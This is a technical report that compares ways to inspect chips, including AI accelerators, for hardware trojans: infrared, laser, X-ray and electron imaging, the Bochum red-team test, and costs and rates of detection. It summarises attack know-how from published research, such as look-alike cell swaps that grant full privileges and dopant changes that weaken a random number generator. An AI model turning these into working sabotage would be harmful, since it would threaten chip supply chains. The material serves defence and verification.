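Adato and colleagues proposed identifying each logic gate as a whole instead of by its individual wires. The short pieces of metal in a gate act like antennas, and how strongly they reflect light depends on its wavelength and polarisation, the direction in which the light wave vibrates. Each type of gate has a different arrangement of metal, so a few brightness readings under different light can identify it. Huang's moving lamps use a similar effect but vary the angle of the light.

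The team tested the idea only in a computer simulation. They took six types of gate from an open-source 45 nm cell library and simulated 20 images, each with 16 or 20 gates in random order. The simulated microscope had an NA of 0.8, which needs no special lens. The team used two thirds of the readings to train a statistical classifier, which picks the most probable gate for a given set of readings, and the rest to test it.

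With five readings per gate, the classifier was right more than 85% of the time, compared with about 16% for random guessing. This assumed the microscope had measured exactly at the centre of each gate. When the team scanned across the image without aligning it as carefully, the classifier got about 70% of the pixels right. Many mistakes were at the boundaries between gates. Others confused similar types, such as AND with OR, which is a problem for security because swapping those two changes what a circuit does.

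On a chip with a million gates, an error rate of 15% would mean 150,000 false alarms. Adato and colleagues expect such errors to be scattered at random. Because the gates of a trojan tend to sit together, they think the method would find trojans more reliably than it would find single gates. But they did not simulate a trojan, and their six gates included no flip-flops or filler cells. The simulation also left out reflections from the wiring above the first metal layer.

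The attraction is speed. One reading per gate-sized spot would cover a square centimetre in two or three minutes, by the team's estimate.

### Laser logic state imaging

Laser logic state imaging can show which of a chip's transistors are switched on, whereas a photograph shows only which parts the chip has. The operator stops the chip's clock to freeze the circuit and makes the supply voltage rise and fall slightly many thousands of times a second. This changes the number of free charges in each transistor, and therefore how the silicon refracts and absorbs light. A laser scans the back of the chip, and a filter picks out the part of the reflection that flickers in time with the voltage. The flicker differs between transistors that are on and those that are off.

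Many hardware trojans do nothing until a rare event triggers them, and most electrical tests miss them while they are dormant. With this method, the inspector doesn't need to know the trigger, because the varying voltage reaches every transistor it supplies.

Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, tried this on three field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). The owner of an FPGA sets its circuit by loading a configuration after manufacture. An attacker can therefore change the circuit without altering the silicon, and an ordinary photograph would not show the change. Two of the chips were 28 nm and 20 nm devices from Xilinx. The third, a 28 nm chip from Microchip, stores its configuration in flash memory.

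The researchers took an image of the chip with a clean configuration, changed something, took another image and subtracted one from the other. Any difference showed up as black and white spots on grey. They first made small changes to the lookup tables, the blocks that an FPGA uses to imitate logic gates. They could see when a table went from unused to used, when one of its inputs changed and when as little as one bit of its contents changed. They also detected a change in a signal's route across the 28 nm Xilinx chip.

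They then loaded two trojans from a public collection onto that chip. One added six logic gates, and the other included a counter with 15 states. Both were clearly visible, even though the researchers had fixed the rest of the design in place to minimize other changes. Two images of the clean design showed no clear differences, so noise was not producing the spots.

The laser spot was about one micron wide, far larger than the transistors. The method still worked because the laser moves in steps of a few nanometres, so the spot covers each transistor many times, along with different neighbours. A solid immersion lens could narrow the spot to 250 nm. Krachenfels and colleagues also cite work in which Intel read single inverters, among the simplest logic gates, on a 14 nm test chip.

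These are strong results, but they don't support the paper's claim that "no malicious modification of the FPGA's configuration stays undetected". The researchers knew what they had changed and where, and they gave no rate of missed changes or false alarms. The number of altered bits did not predict how large a difference appeared in the image. The researchers suspected that the laser was detecting the switches that the bits control rather than the stored bits. If so, a change that moves few switches would be faint. They also did not report comparing two copies of the same chip, which could differ slightly because of manufacturing variation.

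They did not test ordinary chips, whose circuits are fixed at the factory, but they expect that an inspector could check one by laying the design file over an image of its transistors, without a reference chip. The method might miss a change to the wiring alone if the change did not affect the reflected light. But it might reveal trojans that alter only the doping, because doping affects the reflection. Huang considers such trojans invisible to IRIS, electron microscopes and X-ray ptychography.

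#### What the inspector has to do to the board

The laser can leave the chip unharmed, but the team had to modify the circuit boards. The method relies on changes in the supply voltage, which capacitors on the boards smooth out. The team removed all the larger ones from the chip's main supply and connected an outside voltage source on two of the three boards. The Microchip device also had a metal lid, which they pried off with a knife after cooling it in a household freezer. A product in normal use needs its capacitors, so the team suggests fitting switches that can disconnect them for an inspection.

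The microscope was a Hamamatsu PHEMOS-1000, the model that Huang priced at roughly a million dollars. It took 2.1 to 5 milliseconds per pixel. With pixels half a micron apart, a square millimetre would contain four million of them and take two to six hours to scan, or longer at a finer spacing.

An owner may also refuse because the imaging might let an inspector read data stored on the chip. In earlier work, Krachenfels and other researchers used the same kind of imaging to extract a secret key from a microcontroller's memory.

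### X-ray ptychography

X-rays have wavelengths far shorter than the features of a chip, so diffraction limits resolution much less. The X-rays used at security checkpoints can show the size of a die and the wires attached to its package, but silicon is nearly transparent to them, so they reveal little of the circuit. No X-ray lens can form an image of features only a few nanometres across. Ptychography instead computes the image from how the X-rays scatter.

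A narrow, very regular beam passes through a small spot on the sample. A detector behind it records a speckled pattern, in which waves scattered by different parts of the circuit have added up or cancelled out. The detector records the brightness of the waves but not their timing, so one pattern is not enough to work out what the beam passed through. The operator therefore records patterns at a series of overlapping spots. Since neighbouring patterns share part of the sample, a computer can search for the one image that fits them all.

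A single scan gives a flat view with all the layers on top of one another. To separate them, the operator turns the sample slightly, repeats the scan and combines the views, much as a hospital CT scanner does. Mirko Holler's *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* reports that the finest ripples in the speckle set the resolution, not the width of the beam. But the computer needs the sample's position to within a few nanometres, so the instrument tracks it with lasers.

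#### From a sliver to a whole chip

Holler leads this work at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss research centre. The X-rays come from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a building). His team imaged parts of a detector chip and an Intel processor at a resolution of 14.6 nm in all directions, and published the results in *Nature* in March 2017 as *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*. They had the design of the detector chip but not of the processor. The images of the processor showed individual transistors and wires 45 nm wide.

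The researchers cut each sample, only about 10 microns across, out of the chip before scanning it, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3-D X-ray imaging makes the finest details of a computer chip visible*. They had to do this because a chip is flat, so the X-rays would have to pass through millimetres of material when it turned edge-on to the beam. Scanning even a sample this small is slow. The team later scanned another pillar of the same width, and its 914 views took 90 seconds each, or about 23 hours in total.

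By 2019, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute could image a chip without cutting it. They used laminography, which rotates the chip around a tilted axis so that the beam always passes through its thinnest dimension. *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes mounting a whole chip, made on a 16 nm process, and taking a coarse overview before choosing a spot to examine closely. The researchers still had to polish the silicon down to 20 microns to let enough X-rays through.

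The overview covered a 300-micron square at a resolution of 500 nm and took about 30 hours. The close-up covered a disc 40 microns across and about 4 microns deep at a resolution of 18.9 nm and took about 60 hours. The team compared the result with the layout files used to make the chip. An image this detailed could reveal an edit to the wiring, which Huang expected infrared photographs to miss.

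#### The time for one square millimetre

The close-up covered a circle with an area of π × 20², or about 1,257 square microns. A square millimetre is a million square microns, about 796 times as much. At 60 hours per circle, scanning a square millimetre would take 796 × 60 ≈ 47,700 hours, or nearly five and a half years without a break. It would actually take longer, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps.

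The overview was much quicker, covering 0.09 square millimetres in 30 hours. At that rate, a full square millimetre would take about 333 hours, or two weeks. The X-ray image at that setting is no sharper than a good infrared photograph, but it also shows the thicker wiring in the upper layers.

The delay comes mainly from the number of measurements. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) explains that a scan needs a few thousand viewing angles and several hundred beam positions at each. Only a few per cent of the X-rays at the Swiss Light Source were coherent enough to use.

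#### Progress since 2019

In 2024 the PSI team reached a resolution of 4 nm, which the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* calls the best so far. The sample came from an AMD processor, according to Flaherty's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. The researchers replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which let them measure a slight wobble in the beam and correct for it. Collecting the data took 40 hours.

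Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that an upgrade to the synchrotron, then due for completion in 2025, could in theory cut those 40 hours to one. If laminography sped up by the same factor, scanning a square millimetre at 18.9 nm would still take about 50 days. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues say that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They plan to speed up scanning by exploiting the regular way factories build chips.

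Other researchers use machine learning to compute an image from fewer measurements, as in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022). This could save a lot of time, but a network that has learned what circuits normally look like might fill in the normal pattern where an attacker has changed the circuit. Anyone using it for security would first need to test it on altered chips.

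*BeST* (2026) describes a new way of computing the images. The researchers tried it on a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. As in the earlier work, they thinned the chip from the back before measuring it.

Few places have a synchrotron. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* describes using one as expensive but comparable in cost to transmission electron microscopy, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of a sample.

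### X-ray imaging in an ordinary laboratory

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have built an X-ray scanner that fits inside an electron microscope. A beam of electrons hits a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample and produces X-rays, which spread out through the circuit and cast an enlarged shadow on a detector. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanner achieved a resolution of 75 to 80 nm on a chip from a 130 nm process. Commercial X-ray scanners typically have a resolution of 300 nm to one micron.

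Scanning about 1,200 cubic microns took just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with the previous detector. The researchers think two hours would have been enough for a similar image. Scanning a square millimetre would take three to five years at the speed they achieved, and somewhat less than a year at the faster speed.

They had to thin the circuit until only six layers remained and grind the silicon behind it down to 8.6 microns. An earlier paper on the NIST project, *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), acknowledges that the chip stops working during this preparation. It still calls the method "non-destructive" because the same sample can be measured again. The 2017 *Nature* paper uses the word in much the same way, since the scan did not damage the sliver being imaged, but that sliver had already been removed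 from the processor.

Laminography offers the best chance of getting a working chip back because it leaves the die in one piece. But inspectors still have to expose the die and polish it to a fraction of its original thickness, and the X-rays can also damage it. Aidukas and colleagues list a lower X-ray dose among the aims of their new scanning methods.

### Electron microscopes

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. Electrons can have a far shorter wavelength than light, so the microscope can resolve details of a few nanometres. But electrons don't travel far through solid material, so the microscope shows only what is at or just below the surface.

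The transistors lie under all the metal layers, so the analyst first has to remove those layers with acid or by polishing. To map the wiring as well, the analyst photographs each layer before removing it. A more precise version uses a focused beam of ions, or charged atoms, to shave off very thin slices between images. Software then stacks the images into a three-dimensional model.

Slicing destroys the circuit, so nobody can retake a blurred image. The slices can also distort the picture if their surfaces aren't perfectly flat, which is one reason the PSI team wanted an X-ray method with similar resolution.

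An electron microscope is much easier to get access to than a synchrotron, and it shows details that no infrared or laser method can. NIST's researchers describe it as the industry's current choice for inspections that need the highest resolution. Researchers in a red-team study also used one to look for planted changes.

### The methods compared

The table includes the infrared camera for comparison. The X-ray resolutions are not quite comparable with the others, because the PSI team quotes the width of a single line, whereas the diffraction formula gives the distance from one line to the next. Times marked "estimated" are calculated, not measured on a whole chip.

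| Method | Finest detail | Time | Cost | Is the chip still usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera (IRIS) | About 1 micron at best | Under an hour for a small chip | Under €300 by hand, about €5,000 automated | Yes, without leaving its board |
| Laser microscope with solid immersion lens | 100–150 nm | 3 hours to 12 days per cm² (estimated) | About $1 million for the microscope | Yes |
| Multi-spectral imaging (simulated only) | Type of gate, at a scale of about 1 micron | 2–3 minutes per cm² (estimated) | No working system to price | Yes, in principle |
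| Laser logic state imaging | Single-bit changes on an FPGA, with a 1-micron laser spot | 2–6 hours per mm² or longer (estimated) | About $1 million for the microscope | Yes, once the board has its capacitors back |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm on a small sample, 18.9 nm on a whole mounted chip | At 18.9 nm, over 5 years per mm²; at 500 nm, 2 weeks (estimated) | Time at a synchrotron | No if cut; uncertain if only thinned |
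| Laboratory X-ray scanner (NIST) | 75–80 nm | 3–5 years per mm² (estimated) | A modified electron microscope and a large detector | No |
| Scanning electron microscope | A few nanometres | Grows with the number of layers | A laboratory microscope and equipment for removing layers | No |

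## Tests in which a planted change had to be found

An inspector can miss a change to a chip even in a sharp image. To measure how often this happens, researchers can split into a red team, which plants changes, and a blue team, which looks for them without knowing what or where they are. In May 2023 researchers from Bochum, Germany, presented one of the few public tests of this kind, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Using an electron microscope, the blue team found 37 of 40 changes across four chips. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip.

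### The Bochum test

One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed several chips for his PhD and had a factory make them. The team used four of these chips, from 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, along with their design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that Moos altered the design files because nobody could plant a change in a finished chip. The blue team then compared the untouched chips with the altered files. This is a fair test of the comparison because a swapped cell causes the same mismatch whether the swap is in the silicon or in the file.

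In *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the public record of the test data, Puschner, Moos and colleagues report that each design contained ten changes. For each change, Moos replaced one standard cell with a different cell of the same size. Four of the ten swaps involved filler cells and six involved working cells.

The blue team ground and etched each chip from the back until the microscope could photograph its lowest layers, which destroyed the chip. The picture of the 65 nm chip combines 4,225 photographs and covers about 571,000 standard cells. Neighbouring photographs overlap by 10% so software can join them.

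The team then laid the design file, which gives the outline and intended type of every cell, over the picture. Software cut out the patch of picture inside each outline, reversed any rotation or mirroring the designers had applied, and compared the patch with a sample of that type. The sample was the first cell of that type the software found on the same chip, so the team didn't need a second chip as a reference.

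*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of comparison. The first, template matching, compared the two patches as images. If the result was inconclusive, the second compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections to the wiring, which show up as bright dots. The software flagged cells that scored below a threshold, which the team set separately for each chip.

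| Process | Changes found (of 10) | Changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 | 0 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 7 | 3 | 343 |

The blue team found every swap that involved a filler cell. All three misses were at 28 nm, where it found only three of the six swaps between working cells. The samples are small, so finding 30 out of 30 on the older chips is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%, and finding three out of six is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

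Dirt was part of the difficulty with the 28 nm chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on it. The researchers thought a clean room and a microscope designed for photographing chips would help.

Analysing the pictures is fairly quick. Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same ones on a laptop with a newer method, and they describe its running time as comparable to the original's. The analysis took about five hours for the 90 nm chip and 25 to 28 hours for the 28 nm chip, including two to four hours of a person's time for each. These times exclude preparing and photographing the chips.

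### Detection rate and false alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of real changes that the inspector finds. In Bochum it was 37 out of 40, or 92.5%. The false alarm rate is the share of untouched cells that the inspector wrongly flags. The blue team had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, a rate of about 0.03%, or one cell in 3,000.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate are of little use separately, because an inspector can detect every change by flagging every cell, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none. Moving the threshold for flagging a cell improves one rate and worsens the other.

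A false alarm rate of one in 3,000 produces many false alarms on a chip with millions of cells. Suppose a die has ten million cells and an attacker has altered ten of them. At the Bochum rates, the software would flag about nine of the altered cells, along with about 3,300 untouched ones (10,000,000 / 3,000). Only about one in 370 flagged cells would have been altered. An unaltered die would also produce about 3,300 flags, so an inspector could not tell from the total which die had been altered. They would have to look at each flagged cell, which would take about 55 hours at a minute per cell. On a die with a billion cells, it would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

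The false alarm rate varies a lot from chip to chip, however. On the 65 nm chip it was six in 571,000 cells, or about one in 95,000. At that rate, the die with ten million cells would produce about 105 false alarms, which one person could check in two hours.

Large trojans are easier to catch, because the inspector has to notice only one of the altered cells. If each altered cell has a 50% chance of discovery, the chance of missing all six in a group is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. This assumes the chances are independent, which they aren't if the attacker deliberately picks cells that are hard to tell apart.

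### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues describe the 2023 swaps as random replacements and ask what a more careful attacker could do. A factory gives its customers a library of standard cells for each process, and they wanted to know how many cells in each library have different functions but look the same from the back. The count would also show whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images, which better equipment could fix, or from the cells themselves.

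They reduced each type of cell to a pattern of dots. For each type, they took 50 copies from the Bochum pictures, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of the copies. Dirt and noise rarely fall in the same place twice, so this removed most of them. The researchers then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and gave each pair a score:

similarity = matched vias / (matched vias + unmatched vias)

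In one example, 12 vias match and four do not, so the similarity is 12 / 16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28 nm process. But the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one pair with a score of 1, and the 28 nm library had five. The 65 nm library had no such pair, although its closest pairs scored 0.97.

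Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites. An inverter, for example, turns a one into a zero and vice versa, whereas a buffer passes its input on unchanged. Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm were an inverter and a buffer. The researchers call such pairs "invisible inversions".

They conclude that a better microscope would reduce the noise but not solve the problem, since the patterns are the same even after averaging. This conclusion applies to pictures like those taken in Bochum. Two cells with identical vias might still differ in other details of the picture, but template matching, which uses the whole picture, also failed to separate most of the closest pairs.

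The team also measured how often an inspector would miss a swap between look-alikes. They took every cell in the ten most similar pairs of each library and checked it as if the design had called for its partner. At 90 nm their method failed on the identical pair but caught almost all swaps in the other nine. At 28 nm it missed a large share of swaps in the five identical pairs but did much better on the other five. The 65 nm chip had no identical patterns, but the method still missed about half the swaps in two of the pairs because the software often mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.

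#### A second attempt at the 2023 changes

The new method also did better on the original test when the team tried it on the 24 swaps between working cells. It flags a cell when another type fits the picture clearly better than the type in the design file.

| Process | Found in 2023 (of 6) | Found in 2026 (of 6) | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 30 |
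| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 6 | 343 | 91 |

The bright flaws also explain the very large number of false alarms at 65 nm. Template matching works well despite these flaws, so the researchers recommend using the two methods together.

This result is weaker evidence than the 2023 one. The team developed the method on the same pictures, the 2023 paper had already shown cutouts of the changes, and Moos, who had planted them, was on the team. A new set of chips would be a better test.

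#### What an attacker could do with look-alikes

To see whether such swaps could do real damage, the researchers altered the layout of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, gave every program the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys in protected memory. The researchers made these changes only in design files, not in a manufactured chip.

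This trojan is hard to see but easy to catch by testing, because it lets any ordinary program read protected memory. The researchers acknowledge this and say that hiding the change behind a trigger would take many more swapped cells.

Removing the upper layers from the front and photographing the first metal layer would distinguish some look-alikes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect logical opposites to look the same or nearly the same there. An infrared camera would show even less, because it can't resolve single gates at these sizes. The researchers think that electron-microscope techniques that reveal doping could distinguish some of the pairs but would be expensive to use across a whole die.

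#### The proposed defence

The proposed defence is to leave the look-alike cells out of the design. Chip design software accepts a list of cells to avoid, and it can usually build the same logic from other cells. The team banned the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm and laid out the processor again. The area grew by 0.013%, timing worsened by 0.047% and power rose by 0.022%.

An attacker could still take a banned cell from the factory's library, but it would no longer look like any of the cells it could replace. Each library needs only one analysis, using either pictures of a finished chip or the factory's own data. The researchers also want factories to give each type of cell in a library a different via pattern.

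The cost is so low that a designer of security chips has little reason not to do this. But it has to be done before manufacture, so it can't help an inspector examining chips already in service. The study also covers only swaps between cells from the same library, not a factory that draws its own cells or changes the doping.

The researchers predict that the problem will get worse as processes shrink, because smaller cells have more regular layouts. The evidence for this is weak, since they had only one library per process, and their 40 nm library had fewer close look-alikes than their 65 nm one. They also cite a study of a 55 nm library that found no identical patterns.

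### Changes to doping alone

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) proposed a trojan that changes the doping of transistors but leaves every cell and wire in place. Doping gives each region of a transistor one of two electrical types, and changing the type can leave the transistor permanently on or off. The metal layers and the polysilicon, which forms the transistors' gates, stay the same, so the researchers expected the trojan to pass detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good.

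They tried the idea on two designs. One was a component of a cipher, protected against attackers who measure a chip's power consumption. The other was based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to create secret keys. The altered generator produced 128-bit numbers that depended on only 32 unpredictable bits, according to Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*. An attacker who knew about the change would have to try about four billion (2³²) possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸.

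The altered generator's numbers still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness. The generator could also pass the chip's built-in self-test, which feeds in a fixed set of patterns and compresses the results into a 32-bit value. An attacker who knows the patterns can look for an alteration that still gives the right value. Dubrova and colleagues propose that the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, choose the patterns after manufacture so that the factory doesn't know them. The same precaution would strengthen the scan tests that Huang wants to combine with infrared images.

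#### The 2014 reply

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed differences in doping under an electron microscope, nine years before Huang called such changes invisible to that instrument. The team used a chip made in a 180 nm process. Its designers had hidden part of its logic in the doping to make copying harder, using the same principle as the trojan. The team polished the chip down to the contacts, the points where the wiring meets the transistors. Under an optical microscope, the differently doped cells were hard to tell apart. Under an electron microscope, some contacts were clearly brighter than others. A focused ion beam also showed the differences, though less completely.

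A contact's brightness depends on how much electric charge builds up on it. At suitable settings, the microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the chip than it puts in, which leaves the surface positively charged. A positive surface pulls some of the escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, so it looks dark. A contact connected to a large conducting region can draw replacement electrons from that region, so it loses most of its charge and looks bright. The doping determines the size of the region. Two types of doping in two types of surrounding silicon give four combinations, and the microscope could distinguish all four.

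At a magnification of 1,500, only one of the four combinations stood out. Separating all four took about four times the magnification, and therefore up to 4 × 4 = 16 times as many photographs. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that a cipher circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 photographs at the lower magnification, so it could need up to 1,232 at the higher one. The inspector also has to photograph the contacts as an additional layer.

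This result disproves the claim that electron microscopes cannot see doping, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody had to find a few altered transistors in a large and otherwise normal chip. A year later, Dubrova and colleagues still considered such a search extremely difficult for large designs made with modern processes. Measuring power consumption or signal delays is unlikely to help either. They write that such measurements typically find only trojans larger than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design, and the altered generator differs from the original in only a few transistors per affected flip-flop.

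Laser logic state imaging might also reveal such changes, but Krachenfels and colleagues did not try it on a doping trojan.

### Changes in the middle wiring layers

The Bochum pictures show only the lowest layers of each chip. If an attacker reroutes a wire in a higher layer, as in Huang's example of a weakened cipher, every cell stays in place, so neither the blue team's method nor an infrared camera can detect the change.

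Dubrova and colleagues write that inspecting a chip layer by layer with an electron microscope "typically" reveals changed wires and transistors with high probability, but this is a general assessment, not the result of a trial. Such an inspection also takes much more work than the Bochum method, which needs pictures of only the lowest layers. The software must trace the outlines of wires, which is harder than locating dots. Dorschel and colleagues describe extracting such outlines from pictures of the first metal layer as ongoing research.

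X-ray ptychography can also show a chip's wiring, but the Swiss team did not plant a change for anyone to find. The method is also so slow that an inspector would need to know where to look.

### Infrared cameras and newer chips

The Bochum result comes from an electron microscope, so it is weak evidence of how well an infrared camera would do. Huang has not given a detection rate or a false alarm rate for his infrared camera.

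The Bochum approach would be a cheap way to measure both, because no factory would have to make a chip with a trojan. Someone would alter the design file of an open chip, such as the 130 nm one that Huang photographed, and ask an inspector to find where the file differs from an infrared picture of the chip. The imaging would leave the chip intact. The inspector should also receive some unaltered files, to measure how often inspectors report a difference that doesn't exist.

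AI accelerators are made on much newer processes than the 28 nm chip on which the Bochum team began to miss changes. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest that used a 7 nm process. Four teams with 23 chip designers in total tried to make layouts resistant to trojans, while three experts tried to insert them. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. But the contest used only design files, before manufacture, so it did not test whether anyone could find a trojan in an image of a 7 nm chip.

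## What can be inspected on an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is much harder to inspect than the small chips that Huang and the Bochum team photographed. Its die is about as large as a factory can make, its circuits are far denser, and it sits under a heavy cooling system in a server that the owner wants to keep running. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is a well-documented example. The silicon is harder to reach in two newer designs, Blackwell and Rubin.

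### The parts of the module

For large servers, Nvidia sells the H100 on a module called the SXM5. ServeTheHome's *Checking out the NVIDIA H100 in Our First Look at Hopper* (2022) has photographs of one, with the GPU die in the middle of its package and six smaller blocks around it. Five of the blocks are working stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The sixth is there to provide structural support or improve manufacturing yield. The GPU and the memory sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose wiring links them, as Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost* describes.

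Most of the module does no computing. The chip can draw up to 700 watts, and Killian notes in *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* that the circuitry supplying this power takes up far more room than the GPU package. Wccftech reports over 30 voltage regulators. Connectors on the underside join the module to the server.

An inspector could easily find an extra part on the surface by comparing the visible components with a photograph of a module known to be good. Anything inside the interposer would be much harder to find, because the dies cover it from above and the package covers it from below. Finding it would require X-rays or taking the package apart. Infrared would show at most the top die of each memory stack.

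### Reaching the silicon

The back of the H100's die faces up, as infrared inspection requires, but the cooling system covers it. Lenovo's *Remove the rear H100/H200 GPU cold plate module* explains how to expose it in a liquid-cooled server. Two people with a lifting device have to switch the server off and remove its covers, fans, processor unit and power unit. They then loosen 16 screws in a set order, so that the metal cold plates don't tilt, and lift the plates away. Finally, they wipe the heat-conducting material off the die with alcohol, without touching the "extremely delicate" components around it. Before the server can run again, someone has to apply fresh material and reassemble the server.

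In some air-cooled servers, the GPU and its heatsink count as one part, and Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* tells technicians not to separate them. An inspector who separated them anyway would risk damaging an expensive chip, and the owner could reasonably object.

Once clean, the H100 meets two of Huang's conditions. Its bare silicon faces the camera, and TSMC makes it on lightly doped wafers. Image clarity would also depend on whether the back of the chip is polished.

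Large dies take a long time to image. Huang's automatic machine needs roughly 200 photographs, at up to ten seconds each, for a chip of about 24 square millimetres. The H100 die is 34 times larger, so it would need nearly 7,000 photographs, which would take up to 19 hours. At that rate, one machine would take more than 21 years to image 10,000 accelerators. A lower magnification would be much faster and could still show the large blocks, but inspectors would probably have to inspect only a random sample.

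Blackwell and Rubin have metal lids over the silicon. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that the lid spreads heat and helps keep the package from warping. Rubin's lid has two parts, with a stiffener beside it and a layer of liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate. The lid's surface is gold-plated so that the liquid metal doesn't corrode it. Krachenfels and colleagues pried the lid off a much smaller chip with a knife, but an owner would be unlikely to accept this on a part that draws up to 2,300 watts and relies on its lid for cooling and support.

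The lid even hides the size of the dies. When Nvidia showed a Rubin board in October 2025, Tom's Hardware could not work out their dimensions from the pictures (*Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time*), but the markings showed that the package came from Taiwan in the 38th week of 2025. An inspector could check such a date against shipping records, although a forger could copy the marking.

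### How much fits into one infrared spot

NVIDIA (2022) gives the H100's die 80 billion transistors and an area of 814 mm². The average density is therefore

80,000,000,000 / 814,000,000 square microns ≈ 98 transistors per square micron

Infrared imaging can resolve details about one micron apart at best. A square one micron on a side holds about 100 transistors on average, which could make about 25 simple logic gates, such as two-input NANDs, with four transistors each. That average covers the whole die, including memory, which packs its transistors more tightly than logic.

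Real machines would resolve less detail. If Huang's machine resolves 1.5 microns, as its depth of field implies, each spot covers 2.25 square microns and about 55 gates. The MIT machine resolved 3.47 microns, or about 300 gates per spot. Huang's example of a processor trojan needs 10 to 100 extra logic cells. On an H100, these might fit into one to four of the smallest spots, out of 814 million on the die.

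The newer accelerators are denser still. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on two dies, and the largest possible die is about 858 mm² (Readly, 2024). Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Its two main dies are also near the maximum size, and smaller dies beside them handle communication with other chips. The estimates below assume that each main die measures between 800 and 858 mm². The Rubin estimate is slightly too high because some of its transistors are on the smaller dies.

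| Accelerator | Main dies | Transistors | Transistors per square micron | What covers the silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 billion | 98 | Heat-conducting material, then a heatsink or cold plate |
| Blackwell | 2 | 208 billion | 121–130 (estimated) | A metal lid, then the cooling system |
| Rubin | 2, plus smaller dies | 336 billion | 196–210 (estimated) | A two-part metal lid, liquid metal and a cold plate |

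Sharper instruments are too slow or too destructive for inspecting a whole chip. At the speed of the Swiss team's 2019 close-up, X-ray ptychography of an entire H100 at 18.9 nm resolution would take about 4,400 years. If the synchrotron's upgrade makes scanning 40 times faster, the scan would still take about 110 years. Imaging the chip with an electron microscope would destroy it.

### What the large blocks could show

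Infrared inspection could still help identify a chip. Huang thinks checking the large blocks would deter most counterfeits and substitutions, and on an H100 those blocks are very large. The full design has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated units that do most of the computing. Each would cover at most 5.7 mm², even if together they filled the whole die, so a blurred image should be enough to count them. The overall layout should distinguish an H100 from an earlier GPU or a dummy.

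The size of the die is easier to measure but reveals less. Killian reports that an enthusiast known as Locuza estimated the H100's area from a photograph at 822.88 mm², about 1% above Nvidia's figure. The excess may be the strip of silicon that separates neighbouring dies on a wafer. The estimate is closer to the 826 mm² that Readly gives for the previous generation, the A100, than to the H100's real size. An inspector who relied on area could therefore mistake one for the other, although the H100 does a common type of AI calculation 3.2 times as fast by Nvidia's preliminary figures.

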